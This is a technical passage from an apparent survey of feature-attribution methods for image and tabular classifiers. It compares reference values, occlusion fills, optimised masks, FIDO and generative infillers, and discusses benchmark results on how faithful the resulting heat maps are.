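For the linear model this is again $w(x-b)$. For any model, the factor $x-b$ is zero wherever the pixel matches the reference, so with a black reference, the heat map for a photograph of a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the whale. Occlusion with a black square also misses these parts, because covering black skin with black doesn't change the image.

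Integrated gradients gives no credit to a feature whose value equals its reference value. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced the method, regarded this as part of what a reference is, because a missing feature should get no credit. That is reasonable as long as the reference value means "missing". Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a patient's risk from blood sugar and other features. A blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal, but if the reference value is also 0, blood sugar would get no share of the predicted risk.

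A zero reference is especially likely to mislead in tables of yes-or-no features. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, point out that if 0 stands for "absent", a zero reference can never give an absent feature any credit. If a model rules out an infection because the patient has no fever, the explanation would give the lack of fever no credit.

| Replacement | What stays of the region | What it adds | Where it is blind |
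|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Nothing | Dark flat patch, hard edges | Black pixels |
| Mean grey | Nothing | Grey flat patch, usually softer edges | Grey pixels |
| Blur | Colours and large shapes | Soft patch | Pixels that resemble their neighbours |
| Noise | Nothing | Fine texture | Pixels that happen to match the draw |
| Random colour | Nothing | Flat patch in a changing colour | Pixels of the colour drawn |
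| Farthest value | Outlines, in reversed brightness | Extreme contrasts | None |

### Which of them works best?

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several references on 1,000 images that an ImageNet classifier had labelled correctly. They computed integrated gradients with each reference, removed the pixels with the highest attributions and measured how fast the score for the correct class fell, which should happen quickly if the ranking is good.

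Training pictures and uniform noise generally did best as references. Blur did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring, so the best reference seems to depend partly on how the test replaces removed pixels. Picard and colleagues (2025) have since analysed this dependence in *Back to the Baseline*. Sturmfels and colleagues also tried removing a box around each heat map's centre of mass. All the references then performed about equally, and only slightly better than a random heat map. The objects usually sit in the middle of these pictures, so even a random map has its centre in roughly the right place. Sturmfels and colleagues did not name a best reference.

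Haug and colleagues ran a similar comparison on tabular data. They tested four attribution methods, including KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, on five datasets: activity recordings from a motion sensor, card fraud, community crime rates, spam, and the COMPAS records on reoffending. They replaced the highest-ranked features with random noise and measured how far the classifier's F1 score fell. The F1 score is a measure of accuracy that also works for classes of unequal size.

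No reference was best in every case. Constant values, blur, noise centred on the original value and samples from the training data were all competitive, while uniform noise and the farthest record often did no better than a random reference. Uniform noise was among the worst choices for tables, though it had been among the best for pictures. Haug and colleagues suggest that uniform noise produces records unlike any in the data, and that the farthest record may be an outlier.

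Haug and colleagues infer that references work better the more closely they follow the distribution of the data. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why a constant, which follows no distribution, also did well. Perhaps the reference only needs to lie near the middle of the data. They had rescaled their continuous features to have an average of 0, so a reference of zero would be an average record. Blur also did well, but that is little evidence for blurring itself. Because the columns of a table have no natural neighbours, they blurred each record under 1,000 random orderings of its columns and averaged the results, which pulls all the values towards one number. Blur performed almost identically to the constant.

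### Fong and Vedaldi's optimised masks

A sliding square has a fixed shape, whatever its colour. Fong and Vedaldi let an optimiser find the shape instead, which made it much easier to exploit evidence added by the replacement, as their swirls on the rim of a cup showed. They call the search for the smallest region whose deletion destroys the prediction the "deletion game", and the search for the smallest region that is enough to preserve it the "preservation game".

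They fight the artefacts by making the mask too crude to draw them. For GoogLeNet, the optimiser controls a grid of only 28 by 28 values, which the program enlarges and smooths to cover the picture. That leaves 784 free values instead of 50,176. A second measure is to shift the picture by up to a few pixels at random during the optimisation, so that a pattern which works only in one exact position gains nothing. The third is a penalty on differences between neighbouring mask values. Together they give

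$$\min_m \; \lambda_1 \sum_u \bigl(1 - m(u)\bigr) + \lambda_2 \sum_u \lVert \nabla m(u) \rVert_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\bigl[f_c(\Phi(x_\tau, m))\bigr]$$

The first term penalizes deletion, the second penalizes roughness, and the third is the average probability of class $c$ over random shifts $\tau$. $\Phi$ is the edit, usually a blur. Finding one mask takes 300 iterations.

A mask that relies on a peculiarity of blur should stop working with another replacement. Fong and Vedaldi tested this on 5,000 ImageNet pictures. They turned their masks into plain shapes with uniform insides and filled them with a constant colour, noise or blur. All three fillings quickly suppressed the class probability, so the masked regions affect GoogLeNet's prediction under more than one kind of damage. The result doesn't rule out that the three fillings share a side effect, such as an unnatural patch in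 the middle of the picture.

### Dabkowski and Gal's method

Dabkowski and Gal want a single mask whose region is both sufficient and destroying. They write the edited picture as

$$\Phi(X, M) = X \odot M + A \odot (1 - M)$$

where $X$ is the original, $M$ is the mask, $A$ is an "alternative image" that supplies the replacement, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 1 the original shows, and where it is 0 the alternative does. The mask should make the following sum as small as possible:

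$$L(M) = \lambda_1\, TV(M) + \lambda_2\, AV(M) - \log f_c\bigl(\Phi(X, M)\bigr) + \lambda_3\, f_c\bigl(\Phi(X, 1 - M)\bigr)^{\lambda_4}$$

$TV$ is the smoothness penalty, known as total variation. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values:

$$TV(M) = \sum_{(u,v)} (M_u - M_v)^2$$

Here $(u, v)$ runs over all pairs of horizontally or vertically adjacent pixels. A jump in the mask from 0 to 1 between two neighbours adds 1 to the penalty, while ten steps of 0.1 add only 0.1 in total. Speckled patterns get a very large penalty because they contain many such jumps.

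$AV$ is the average value of the mask, so it penalises large regions. The third term is small when the classifier is confident about the class from the marked region alone. The fourth is small when the class is unlikely under the inverted mask $1 - M$, which replaces the marked region and keeps the rest. The exponent makes further reductions in probability matter even when the probability is already low. With the values that Dabkowski and Gal used on ImageNet, $\lambda_3 = 5$ and $\lambda_4 = 0.3$, reducing the probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the sum by about 0.94. Without the exponent, it would lower the sum by only 0.05, so removing the last traces of the object would make little difference.

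Fong and Vedaldi search for the best mask separately for each picture. Dabkowski and Gal object that this is slow and fits the mask too closely to one picture, so the method needs a heavy smoothness penalty and the masks come out blurry. They instead train a second network to draw the masks. It takes a picture and a class, produces a mask in one pass, and handles more than a hundred pictures per second. Because it uses the same weights for every picture, it can't easily overfit to each one.

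This masking model is a U-Net, a network that condenses a picture and then builds it up again to full detail. Its first half is a ResNet-50 with fixed weights, pretrained on ImageNet. Dabkowski and Gal trained a separate masking model on 250,000 pictures for each classifier they wanted to explain. In each round, the masking model produces a mask, the classifier scores the two edited pictures, and the training procedure adjusts the masking model, but not the classifier, to lower $L$.

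They found that a masking model trained only with correct labels ignores the label and marks whatever object dominates the picture. So in 30% of cases they gave the model the name of a class that was not in the picture and applied only the area penalty. The best response to a wrong label is then an empty mask, so the model has to use the label.

The choice of $A$ is the step that deals most directly with introduced evidence. The training program draws a new alternative image each time it edits a picture. Half the time this is a strongly blurred copy, and otherwise it is a random colour with added noise. A green patch that helped "giraffe" in one round may be purple or blurred in the next, so the masking model can't learn to rely on any particular replacement. Dabkowski and Gal write that this greatly improved the masks, but they give no figures.

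The method's replacements are still simple, but a second model with its own weaknesses decides where they go, which weakens the case for simplicity. Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that their masking model might have biases and that someone should study them. They also trained a masking model from scratch on CIFAR-10, a dataset of much smaller images, and still got clear masks, so the method does not depend on a pre-trained network.

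### Good boxes, but whose evidence?

Dabkowski and Gal tested the masks by drawing the tightest box around each marked region. A box counted as correct if its overlap with a human-drawn box around the object was more than half of the total area the two covered. The error was 36.9% for GoogLeNet. Fong and Vedaldi's iterative masks had an error of 43.1%, and a central box covering half the picture had an error of 46.3%. The sliding grey square did worse than the central box, with an error of 48.6% in the best of the three variants Fong and Vedaldi tried.

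The second test avoids replacement values. It crops the picture to the box, enlarges the crop and gives it to the classifier:

$$s = \ln\bigl(\max(a, 0.05)\bigr) - \ln p$$

Here $a$ is the crop's share of the picture's area and $p$ is the probability of the correct class. Lower scores are better. A crop covering a quarter of the picture scores about −1.28 if the probability is 0.9 and about 0.92 if it is 0.1. The masking model averaged 0.318, the central box 0.645 and the whole picture 1.366. Human-drawn boxes did slightly better than the masking model, with 0.284.

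These are good results for finding objects, but they don't establish whether the maps are good explanations. Sarpong and Commey define a faithful attribution as one that reflects what the model does, rather than what a human would do with the same input, and a box drawn by a person reflects the human view. In their introduction, Dabkowski and Gal give the example of a classifier that recognises polar bears by the snow around them. A faithful map would mark the snow, which the localisation test would count as an error. The test would instead pass a map that marked the bear, although that map wouldn't show the developer that the classifier relies on snow.

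In a milder case, Fong and Vedaldi's mask for a picture labelled "chocolate sauce" marked a spoon more strongly than the jar of sauce, and when they blurred the two by hand, the spoon did matter more. They think this is because ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars. They also say they didn't expect their method to localise objects well, since it looks for the smallest region that matters, which may be only part of an object or outside it.

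Sturmfels and colleagues built a test in which the correct explanation was known. They altered pictures of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner indicated the digit, from 0 for a zero to 255 for a nine. A network trained on these pictures was over 99% accurate, and removing the corner confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, drew neat outlines of the digits that looked like a good explanation. Integrated gradients, averaged over training pictures used as reference values, highlighted the corner.

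The crop test is better in this respect because it uses the classifier. But it measures whether a region is sufficient for the classification, and a sufficient region may not be the one the classifier relied on in the full image. The ImageNet boxes got the best score, even though the people who drew them knew nothing about GoogLeNet.

Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, show most directly that better localisation need not mean a better explanation of a classifier. They trained one masking model against a single fixed ResNet-50 and another against a pool of 30 versions of a classifier that kept learning from masked pictures. The first had a localisation error of 39.7% and the second 35.8%. The second produces better bounding boxes because it is trained to find anything that some classifier could use.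 Phang and colleagues warn that for the same reason it may be inadequate for interpreting a specific classifier.

They also changed one component at a time to see which ones helped. With a fixed classifier, any single objective (keeping the class recognisable from the marked region, or spoiling the prediction from the rest) gave an error of 39.7% to 41.2% on their development pictures. Using both kinds together reduced it to 35.7%, which supports Dabkowski and Gal's decision to combine them. Access to the classifier's late layers mattered even more. A masking model that saw only the first of five layers had an error of 48.2%, against 37.9% for one that saw only the last.

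The choice of replacement hardly mattered in Phang and colleagues' experiments. They normally set the removed pixels to zero, and switching to blur moved the localisation error from 36.1% to 36.2%. Two generative fillers did not help either. Jain and colleagues had found that changing the replacement colour could overturn a ResNet's explanation almost completely. Both results can hold, because a mask that a network has learned to draw around objects will stay there whatever fills the gap. Localisation error is therefore a poor basis for choosing a reference value. It also changed little when the training data were cut. A masking model trained on ten pictures per class came within 0.7 points of one trained for the same number of steps on all the pictures, evidently because finding the main object is easy once the classifier's late layers are available.

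### References at the decision boundary

One can choose a reference input that is neutral for the decision, rather than a colour that looks neutral to a person. Suppose a bank grants a loan if the model's output is above 0.5. Izzo and colleagues call 0.5 the neutrality value and look for a reference input with exactly that output. The attributions then explain the difference between an applicant's score and 0.5.

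Many inputs lie on the decision boundary, and the explanation depends on which one is used as the reference. For example, a model might compute a score by adding an income rating to 20 and subtracting a debt rating, where both ratings range from 0 to 100. It approves anyone who scores above zero. An applicant with an income rating of 70 and a debt rating of 30 scores 60. Compared with a borderline case with ratings of 0 and 20, her income contributes 70 points and her debt contributes −10. Compared with another borderline case with ratings of 40 and 60, each contributes 30. Her debt therefore lowers her score relative to the first reference and raises it relative to the second.

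Izzo and colleagues narrow the choice by treating the features alike. They set every feature that raises the output to the same percentile $p$ of the data, and every feature that lowers it to the percentile $1 - p$, and then vary $p$ until the output reaches the boundary. In the example,

$$100p - 100(1 - p) + 20 = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.4$$

which picks out the second borderline case, with an income of 40 and a debt of 60. For a single-layer model whose output rises or falls steadily with each feature, they prove that such a point exists. Larger networks need a separate reference for each unit of the first hidden layer, and the cost of finding them grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

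The tests used 100 artificial datasets and records of credit-card clients. As more features were removed, only the neutral reference brought the model's confidence steadily down to zero. The model's confidence at that reference is zero by design, so this result is weaker evidence than it may seem. In tests that retrained the model without the top-ranked features, averaging over training data did best on the artificial datasets, and the neutral reference did best on the credit-card data.

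The method suits yes-or-no decisions with a known threshold. Its meaning is less clear for a network with 1,000 classes, which has a boundary between every pair of them. Being on the boundary is also different from having no information, because strong evidence on both sides can balance out. A borderline applicant, for example, may have an excellent income and terrible debts.

Researchers can also learn reference values from the model. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) does this and checks the results on a decision rule whose structure gives the true Shapley values. The learned references gave values closer to the true ones than the alternatives did. The paper also makes a weaker argument. Another method's reference values gave a capital gain of zero a large positive score for "earns over $50,000", and the paper treats this score as abnormal. It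 may be, but the score would be correct for a model that predicts a higher income for people without capital gains than for the reference. Rejecting a reference because its explanation looks odd repeats the mistake of the localisation test.

### A healthy patient as the reference

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) discusses diseases that show up as something missing. For example, manometry measures the pressure in the oesophagus while a patient swallows, and in some disorders the normal pressure wave is weak or absent. An all-zero reference also has no pressure wave, so it barely differs from the patient's recording where the disease appears. Path attribution methods then give almost no attribution to the signs needed for the diagnosis.

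One proposed method compares a patient's scan with a healthy version of the same scan. It creates the healthy version with a trained variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a scan into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it from them. The method compresses the patient's scan, adjusts the numbers step by step until the classifier predicts "normal" with high confidence, and rebuilds the scan from the adjusted numbers. Integrated gradients then runs from the synthetic healthy scan to the real one.

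Geiger and colleagues scored the references by comparing the heat maps with regions marked as diseased in the datasets. The numbers below are areas under the ROC curve, the chance that a pixel inside the marked region scores higher than one outside it. Random scores would give 0.5.

| Reference | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| All ones | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
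| Blurred scan | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Uniform noise | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Average over 50 training scans | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Synthetic healthy scan | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Average over 50 synthetic healthy scans | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

The healthy scan helps most in manometry, where the argument for it is strongest. On chest X-rays, an all-white reference did best, and Geiger and colleagues say that their generator often failed to produce convincing healthy X-rays. On brain scans, where tumours mostly appear bright, a reference of all zeros did almost as well as the healthy scan. Even in manometry, 73% of the total attribution fell outside the marked region with the healthy reference, compared with 82% to 91% with the ordinary references.

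Two doubts remain. The scores again measure agreement with human markings, so a map can score well by showing where the disease is, even if the classifier did not use that region. And the factor $x_i - b_i$ means that the map can be nonzero only where the generator changed the scan. If the classifier relies on a hospital's label in the corner of the scan and the generator does not change the label, the label will get no attribution. Using a healthy scan as the reference gives the comparison a sensible meaning, "this patient against a healthy one", but it requires a second model, which a simple reference does not.

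### Does averaging over many references cancel the bias?

If one colour favours one class and another colour favours a different one, it is natural to use many and average. For the linear model the average is easy to work out:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} w(x - b_j) = w(x - \bar b)$$

where $\bar b$ is the mean of the references. Averaging over black and white is therefore the same as using mid-grey. A grey pixel with a weight of 3 scores 1.5 against black and −1.5 against white, which averages to 0. The blind spot has only moved. Other models can benefit, however. If a unit outputs 1 for mid-grey and 0 for black or white, a grey pixel scores 1 against both, and the average is 1.

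Averaging over several replacement values removes the evidence they introduce only if that evidence averages to zero. The evidence lost is the same for every replacement, so averaging doesn't affect it. If three colours introduce 0.5, 0 and −0.5 for a class, the average is zero. If they introduce 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the average is 0.3, and more draws of the same kind will only make the estimate of 0.3 more precise. Jain and colleagues found that black, the average colour, random colours and noise all shifted a ResNet's predictions in much the same way. Averaging over them should reduce the disagreement between red and blue patches, but it would keep the shift that patches cause whatever their colour.

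The medical results fit this pattern. Averaging over 50 synthetic healthy scans instead of using one raised the chest X-ray score from 0.79 to 0.82, presumably because the flaws of individual scans cancelled out. Averaging over 50 training scans did worse than a single all-zero reference on two of the three datasets. Geiger and colleagues point out that each of these 50 comparisons gradually turns a patient's scan into someone else's, through stages that resemble no real anatomy.

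Averaging over references still requires choosing a distribution to draw them from, which leads Sturmfels and colleagues to ask, "Have we simply postponed the problem?" Averaging also takes more computation, because each additional reference needs its own run.

A method that varies the picture may still start from a single replacement value. In *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space*, Valois, Niinuma and Fukui are concerned that a drop in the output may come from the unnatural picture rather than the covered region. They apply many random changes, such as rotations and colour shifts, to the picture with and without a covered patch, and compare the two sets of internal responses. This makes the result depend less on one version of the photograph. But they set the patch to zero before applying the changes, so every covered version starts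 from the same black patch.

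## Filling the gap with what is likely given the rest

One way to choose references is to draw them from what the region could plausibly have contained, given the rest of the picture. A hole in a lawn would then be filled with various kinds of grass, and occasionally a dandelion or a ball, but never a grey square.

People who hold this view ask what output the classifier would have given if it had not seen region $r$. Their answer is an average of its outputs over everything that the region could have been:

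$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})}\bigl[\,p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}, x_r)\,\bigr]$$

Here $x_{\setminus r}$ is the rest of the picture, and the average gives likely contents $x_r$ more weight than unlikely ones. If the classifier's probabilities were all correct, this average would be the correct probability for someone who sees only the rest. Real classifiers are less reliable, so for them the formula is only a definition. It is appealing because every picture in the average resembles those the classifier was trained on.

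The formula also gives the number we lacked when we split the occlusion score into evidence lost and evidence introduced. Suppose the model scores "giraffe" at 0.9 for the intact picture, and at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 for three equally likely fills. The fills average 0.6, so the region contributed 0.3. Relative to that average, the individual fills introduce 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2, which must add up to zero under this definition.

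Nobody has the true distribution $p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})$ for photographs, so the experimenter needs a second model, an infiller, to generate contents for the gap. Sarpong and Commey describe this as the drawback of avoiding unnatural inputs, and most of the disagreement about filling gaps with likely content concerns the infiller.

### Prediction difference analysis

*Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) builds on the method of Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, which draws replacement values for a feature without regard to the other features. Zintgraf and colleagues made the draws depend on the surrounding pixels. To keep this feasible, they assumed that a pixel depends mainly on its close neighbours, and in the same way everywhere in the picture, so they needed only a statistical model of small patches.

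Their program slides an inner patch of 10 by 10 pixels across the picture. An outer patch of 14 by 14 surrounds it, which leaves a frame two pixels wide. The program draws new contents for the inner patch from a multivariate normal distribution, given the 96 pixels of the frame, and runs the classifier. It does this ten times and averages the probabilities. The score compares the odds of the class with and without the patch:

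$$\text{WE}_r = \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x)}{1 - p(c \mid x)} - \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x_{\setminus r})}{1 - p(c \mid x_{\setminus r})}$$

A score of 1 means that the patch doubled the odds. If the probability is 0.9 for the intact picture and 0.6 on average without the patch, the odds fall from 9 to 1.5 and the score is about 2.6. Because the patches overlap, each pixel gets the average score of all the patches that contain it. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 46,225 patch positions, so ten draws per position require 462,250 runs of the classifier. Zintgraf and colleagues needed 20 to 70 minutes per picture, depending on the classifier.

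Two neighbouring pixels are enough to show the effect of conditioning. If brightness has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and neighbours have correlation $\rho$, then a pixel whose neighbour has brightness $x_n$ follows a normal distribution with

$$\text{mean} = \mu + \rho\,(x_n - \mu), \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sigma\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$$

With $\mu = 0.5$, $\sigma = 0.2$, $\rho = 0.95$ and a bright neighbour at 0.8, the draws centre on 0.785 with a standard deviation of only 0.06. Replacing a pixel that was originally 0.8 barely changes the image, so the score will usually be close to zero however the classifier uses the pixel. The change is much larger if the original was a dark 0.2. A pixel therefore scores high only if the classifier responds to it and its neighbours do not predict its value.

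Zintgraf and colleagues count this as an advantage because they regard predictable pixels as redundant. In their picture of a saxophone, sampling replacement values without regard to neighbouring pixels gave high scores to pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours, while sampling conditionally on the neighbours concentrated the scores around the object. They show this effect in a few pictures but do not measure it.

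The narrow frame limits what the method can remove. The map for a cockatoo marks the face as evidence for the class and parts of the body as evidence against it, probably because the body also fits the second-ranked class, "white wolf". But in the middle of a white body the frame is white, so the draws will be mostly white too. The body therefore stays visible in every run, and the scores can reflect only the detail inside each small patch.

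### FIDO and the search for small regions

*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) combined conditional filling with Dabkowski and Gal's smallest sufficient and smallest destroying regions. Its method, FIDO, can remove any set of pixels at once and uses a neural network to fill the gaps.

Each pixel $u$ has a probability $\theta_u$ of staying in the picture, so its dropout rate is $1 - \theta_u$. In every round the program draws several masks $z$ from these probabilities, with $z_u = 1$ for a kept pixel and 0 for a dropped one. The infiller completes each picture, the classifier scores it, and an optimiser adjusts the probabilities. With $s$ for the log-odds of the class and $\phi(x, z)$ for the completed picture, the two objectives are

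$$\text{destroying:}\quad \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_z\Bigl[\,s(\phi(x,z)) + \lambda \sum_u (1 - z_u)\Bigr]$$

$$\text{sufficient:}\quad \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_z\Bigl[-s(\phi(x,z)) + \lambda \sum_u z_u\Bigr]$$

The first objective is to find a small set of pixels whose removal lowers the score, and the second is to find a small set that preserves the score when kept. The paper prints the two size penalties swapped, which contradicts its written description. All probabilities start at 0.5. The resulting probabilities after 300 rounds, which take about a minute on one graphics processor, serve as the heat map.

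An infiller needs a mask that marks each pixel as either visible or missing. Fong and Vedaldi's masks can also take values in between, such as a mix of 70% original pixel and 30% blur. When Chang and colleagues put their infiller into Fong and Vedaldi's method, they had to threshold the mask, and the results varied widely with the threshold they chose.

The destroying objective produced more artefacts than the sufficient objective. Chang and colleagues suspect it is too easy to satisfy, since the score falls if any of the 999 other classes gains, whereas the sufficient objective needs fills that favour one particular class. They used the sufficient objective for the remaining experiments, in which the infiller mostly has to generate a background around a fragment of the object.

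### Six fills compared

Chang and colleagues ran FIDO with six kinds of fill. The mean colour and a random colour with noise ignore the rest of the picture, and a blur only smears it. "Local" uses the average of the visible pixels in a 15 by 15 window. The other two are neural infillers, a variational autoencoder (VAE) and a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained against a second network that is itself trained to distinguish the GAN's output from real photographs.

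For 1,971 ImageNet pictures, the FIDO paper measured how much of each heat map lay outside the human-drawn box around the object, and the GAN fill left the smallest share there. The paper treats the part outside the box as a stand-in for artefacts. But it also praises FIDO for marking the net around a tench, a fish, as context that the classifier apparently uses, and a box test can easily count such context as an artefact.

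A second test, on 1,533 pictures, removed pixels in order of their scores and measured how many it took to lower the log-odds by a given percentage. The GAN fill needed the fewest, but the test filled the removed pixels with the same GAN, which Chang and colleagues concede may favour it. They point out that the VAE and local fills also beat the mean, blur and random colour, so the match between method and test can't be the whole explanation. The match could still be part of the explanation, because the VAE and local fills continue the surroundings, as the GAN does.

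They reported both the localisation error and Dabkowski and Gal's crop score for a ResNet on all 50,000 validation pictures. Lower is better in both columns.

| Heat map | Localisation error | Crop score |
|---|---|---|
| FIDO, mean colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| FIDO, blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| FIDO, random colour | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| FIDO, local average | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| FIDO, VAE | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| FIDO, GAN | 57.0% | −0.021 |
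| Dabkowski and Gal's masking model | 47.8% | 0.076 |
| Human-drawn box | 0.0% | 0.392 |

The GAN fill has the worst localisation error and the best crop score. Small regions would explain both, since a box around a bird's head fails the overlap test but can still be enough for the classifier. The crop score, which involves no infiller, is again the better guide, and by that measure the GAN clearly helps FIDO. But the masking model trained with blur and random colours comes second, well ahead of FIDO with a VAE, so a good search with simple replacements can do better than a weaker infiller.

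Chang and colleagues removed random pixels from 1,000 pictures, filled the gaps and recorded the ResNet's probability for the original class. The probability was highest when the VAE or GAN filled the gaps. Chang and colleagues count that as a sign of quality, because the object should stay recognisable after random removal. They may well be right, but an infiller that restores the evidence for the class would also produce high probabilities.

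### An infiller inside older methods

Whereas FIDO changed both the search and the fill, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) changed only the fill in existing methods. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, they used DeepFill, the GAN infiller that Chang and colleagues had used, to fill the regions removed by the sliding square, LIME, and a simplified version of Fong and Vedaldi's optimised mask.

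A picture of a freight car illustrates why filling the gap with likely content could help. The classifier gives the intact picture a probability of 0.832 for "freight car". When a grey square covers part of the car, the probability falls to 0.391. When LIME greys out patches of the background and leaves the car in view, it falls to 0.003.

The infiller removed much of this side effect. Replacing a 53-by-53-pixel square outside the object's box changed the probability by 0.09 on average with grey and by 0.04 with infilled content. Agarwal and Nguyen also examined the top labels for 100,000 of LIME's altered pictures. About a fifth of the labels were "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-woods" (a mushroom) when the patches were grey, while the labels were spread almost evenly over the classes with infilling.

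The next test measured accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet pictures. The deletion score is the area under the probability curve as the highest-ranked pixels are set to zero. Lower is better, and a random map scores 0.208.

| Method | Localisation error, original | Localisation error, infilled | Deletion score, original | Deletion score, infilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding square | 41.9% | 38.95% | 0.200 | 0.177 |
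| LIME | 28.05% | 26.55% | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| Simplified optimised mask | 24.4% | 24.03% | 0.153 | 0.131 |

The infiller helped in every row. The deletion result is the stronger evidence, because that test replaces pixels with zeros and is therefore not built to favour the infilled maps. The infiller's gains in localisation are small. Fong and Vedaldi's original method had an error of 29.35%, so simplifying the mask search reduced the error by about 5 points, and adding the infiller reduced it by another 0.4.

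Robustness also improved. Agarwal and Nguyen ran LIME five times on the same picture with different random samples, and the heat maps agreed with each other more when the patches were filled by the infiller than when they were greyed out. The advantage was larger with 150 patches than with 50. The infiller also made the sliding square's heat maps less sensitive to the size of the square, by two of three similarity measures, and the optimised mask less sensitive to its resolution. For birds and medium-sized objects, however, ordinary LIME was often more stable.

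Agarwal and Nguyen also tested directly whether infilling removes an object. They cut 1,000 birds out along their outlines, filled the holes in four ways and ran another classifier, Inception-v3, on the results. It still classified the species correctly in 26.4% of the blurred pictures, 13.3% of the grey ones, 8.9% of the infilled ones and 4.4% of those filled with noise. They emphasise that infilling removes more of the object than blur or grey, but noise removes more still. The 8.9% may be legitimate, if the habitat points to the species, or it may be too high because the infiller left traces of the bird.

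### What the infiller adds

The infiller can also add parts of the object where there were none. Agarwal and Nguyen gave DeepFill the reverse task on 50 bird pictures, keeping the bird and filling in the background. The new backgrounds contained feathers and beaks, because DeepFill had learned to fill holes with content that matches their surroundings, which here were the bird.

FIDO's sufficient objective has the infiller replace the hidden part of an image with what is likely given the visible part. If a few visible feathers lead the GAN to paint more feathers, a tiny region can look sufficient because the painted feathers also support the classification. FIDO's boxes did well on the crop score, which involves no infilling, and this is some evidence against that explanation. However, the crop score does not measure how much of the confidence during the search came from painted feathers.

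A classifier can come to rely on generated content. *Fragment-Aware Vision Transformers for Fresco-Fragment Style Classification* (2026) compares networks that identify the style of broken wall paintings. One of them uses images in which an infiller has generated the area around the fragment. On 100 test fragments, 28% of that network's positive attribution fell on the generated background, while the two networks without infilling placed about 10% on the background. The paper presents this as a caution for work on cultural heritage.

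Practice also differs from theory in that the formula averages the output over many fills, while DeepFill returns one completed picture for each mask. With the VAE, Chang and colleagues got better results from the network's mean prediction than from random samples. However, the output for the average fill can differ from the average output over all fills. The unit in the earlier example outputs 1 for mid-grey and 0 for black or white. If a missing pixel is equally likely to be black or white, the average output is 0, but the average fill is mid-grey, which gives an output of 1.

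With photographs, no one can check an infiller's draws against the true distribution. In *MotionBench-XAI*, Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026) instead used five synthetic datasets of movement, for which they could calculate the likely contents of any gap exactly. They trained classifiers on these data, divided each sequence into time windows and computed Shapley values with different replacements. The error below is 1 minus the correlation with the exact Shapley values of the same type, conditional or independent, so 0 means perfect correlation.

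| Replacement | Gaussian | Skeleton | Heavy-tailed | Periodic gait | Skeleton with gait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from other sequences (independent) | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Learned infiller, VAE type | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Learned infiller, flow matching | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Draws from the true conditional distribution | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

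On the first three datasets, the VAE-type infiller beat copying by a wide margin, while the other learned infiller did no better than copying. Both learned infillers failed on periodic movement. Papillon and colleagues attribute this to a poor choice of parts, since every window repeats the same information and should get about the same score. That is a fair warning about time windows, but draws from the true distribution kept the error at 0.22 on the same data, so much of the failure must come from the learned infillers.

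The VAE-type infiller even had lower error than the true distribution on three datasets. To compute the benchmark's target, Papillon and colleagues fill each gap with the average of the likely contents and run the classifier once, whereas the methods under test average only five draws. An infiller whose draws vary too little lands closer to that target, which may explain the VAE-type infiller's low error. The result therefore supports the claim that some learned infillers come close to the average fill, which is narrower than the claim the original formula needs.

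### Diffusion models as infillers

Recent image generators produce far more convincing fills than the GANs of 2018. Many are diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from noise and removing it step by step. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) lists applications such as removing tumours from medical scans, and describes the altered pictures as staying in-distribution. This is plausible for a realistic fill, but a fill can look real to a person without being likely given the rest of the image. For instance, healthy tissue that replaces a lesion looks real even if the rest of the scan makes it unlikely.

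Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, test heat maps made by other methods by deliberately filling the gap with evidence for a known class instead of likely contents. They mask the 10% to 50% of the picture that a heat map ranks highest, then fill it using Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, with the name of the classifier's second-ranked class as the prompt. The heat map gets credit if the prediction changes to that class. Because the intended class is known, accidental changes to "jigsaw puzzle" are easy to discard.

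The generator limits what this approach can test. Cohen and colleagues had to use only classes that Stable Diffusion can draw, and they limited masks to 50% because the generator often fills larger ones with another object of the second class. The prediction can then change even if the masked region had little to do with the original prediction.

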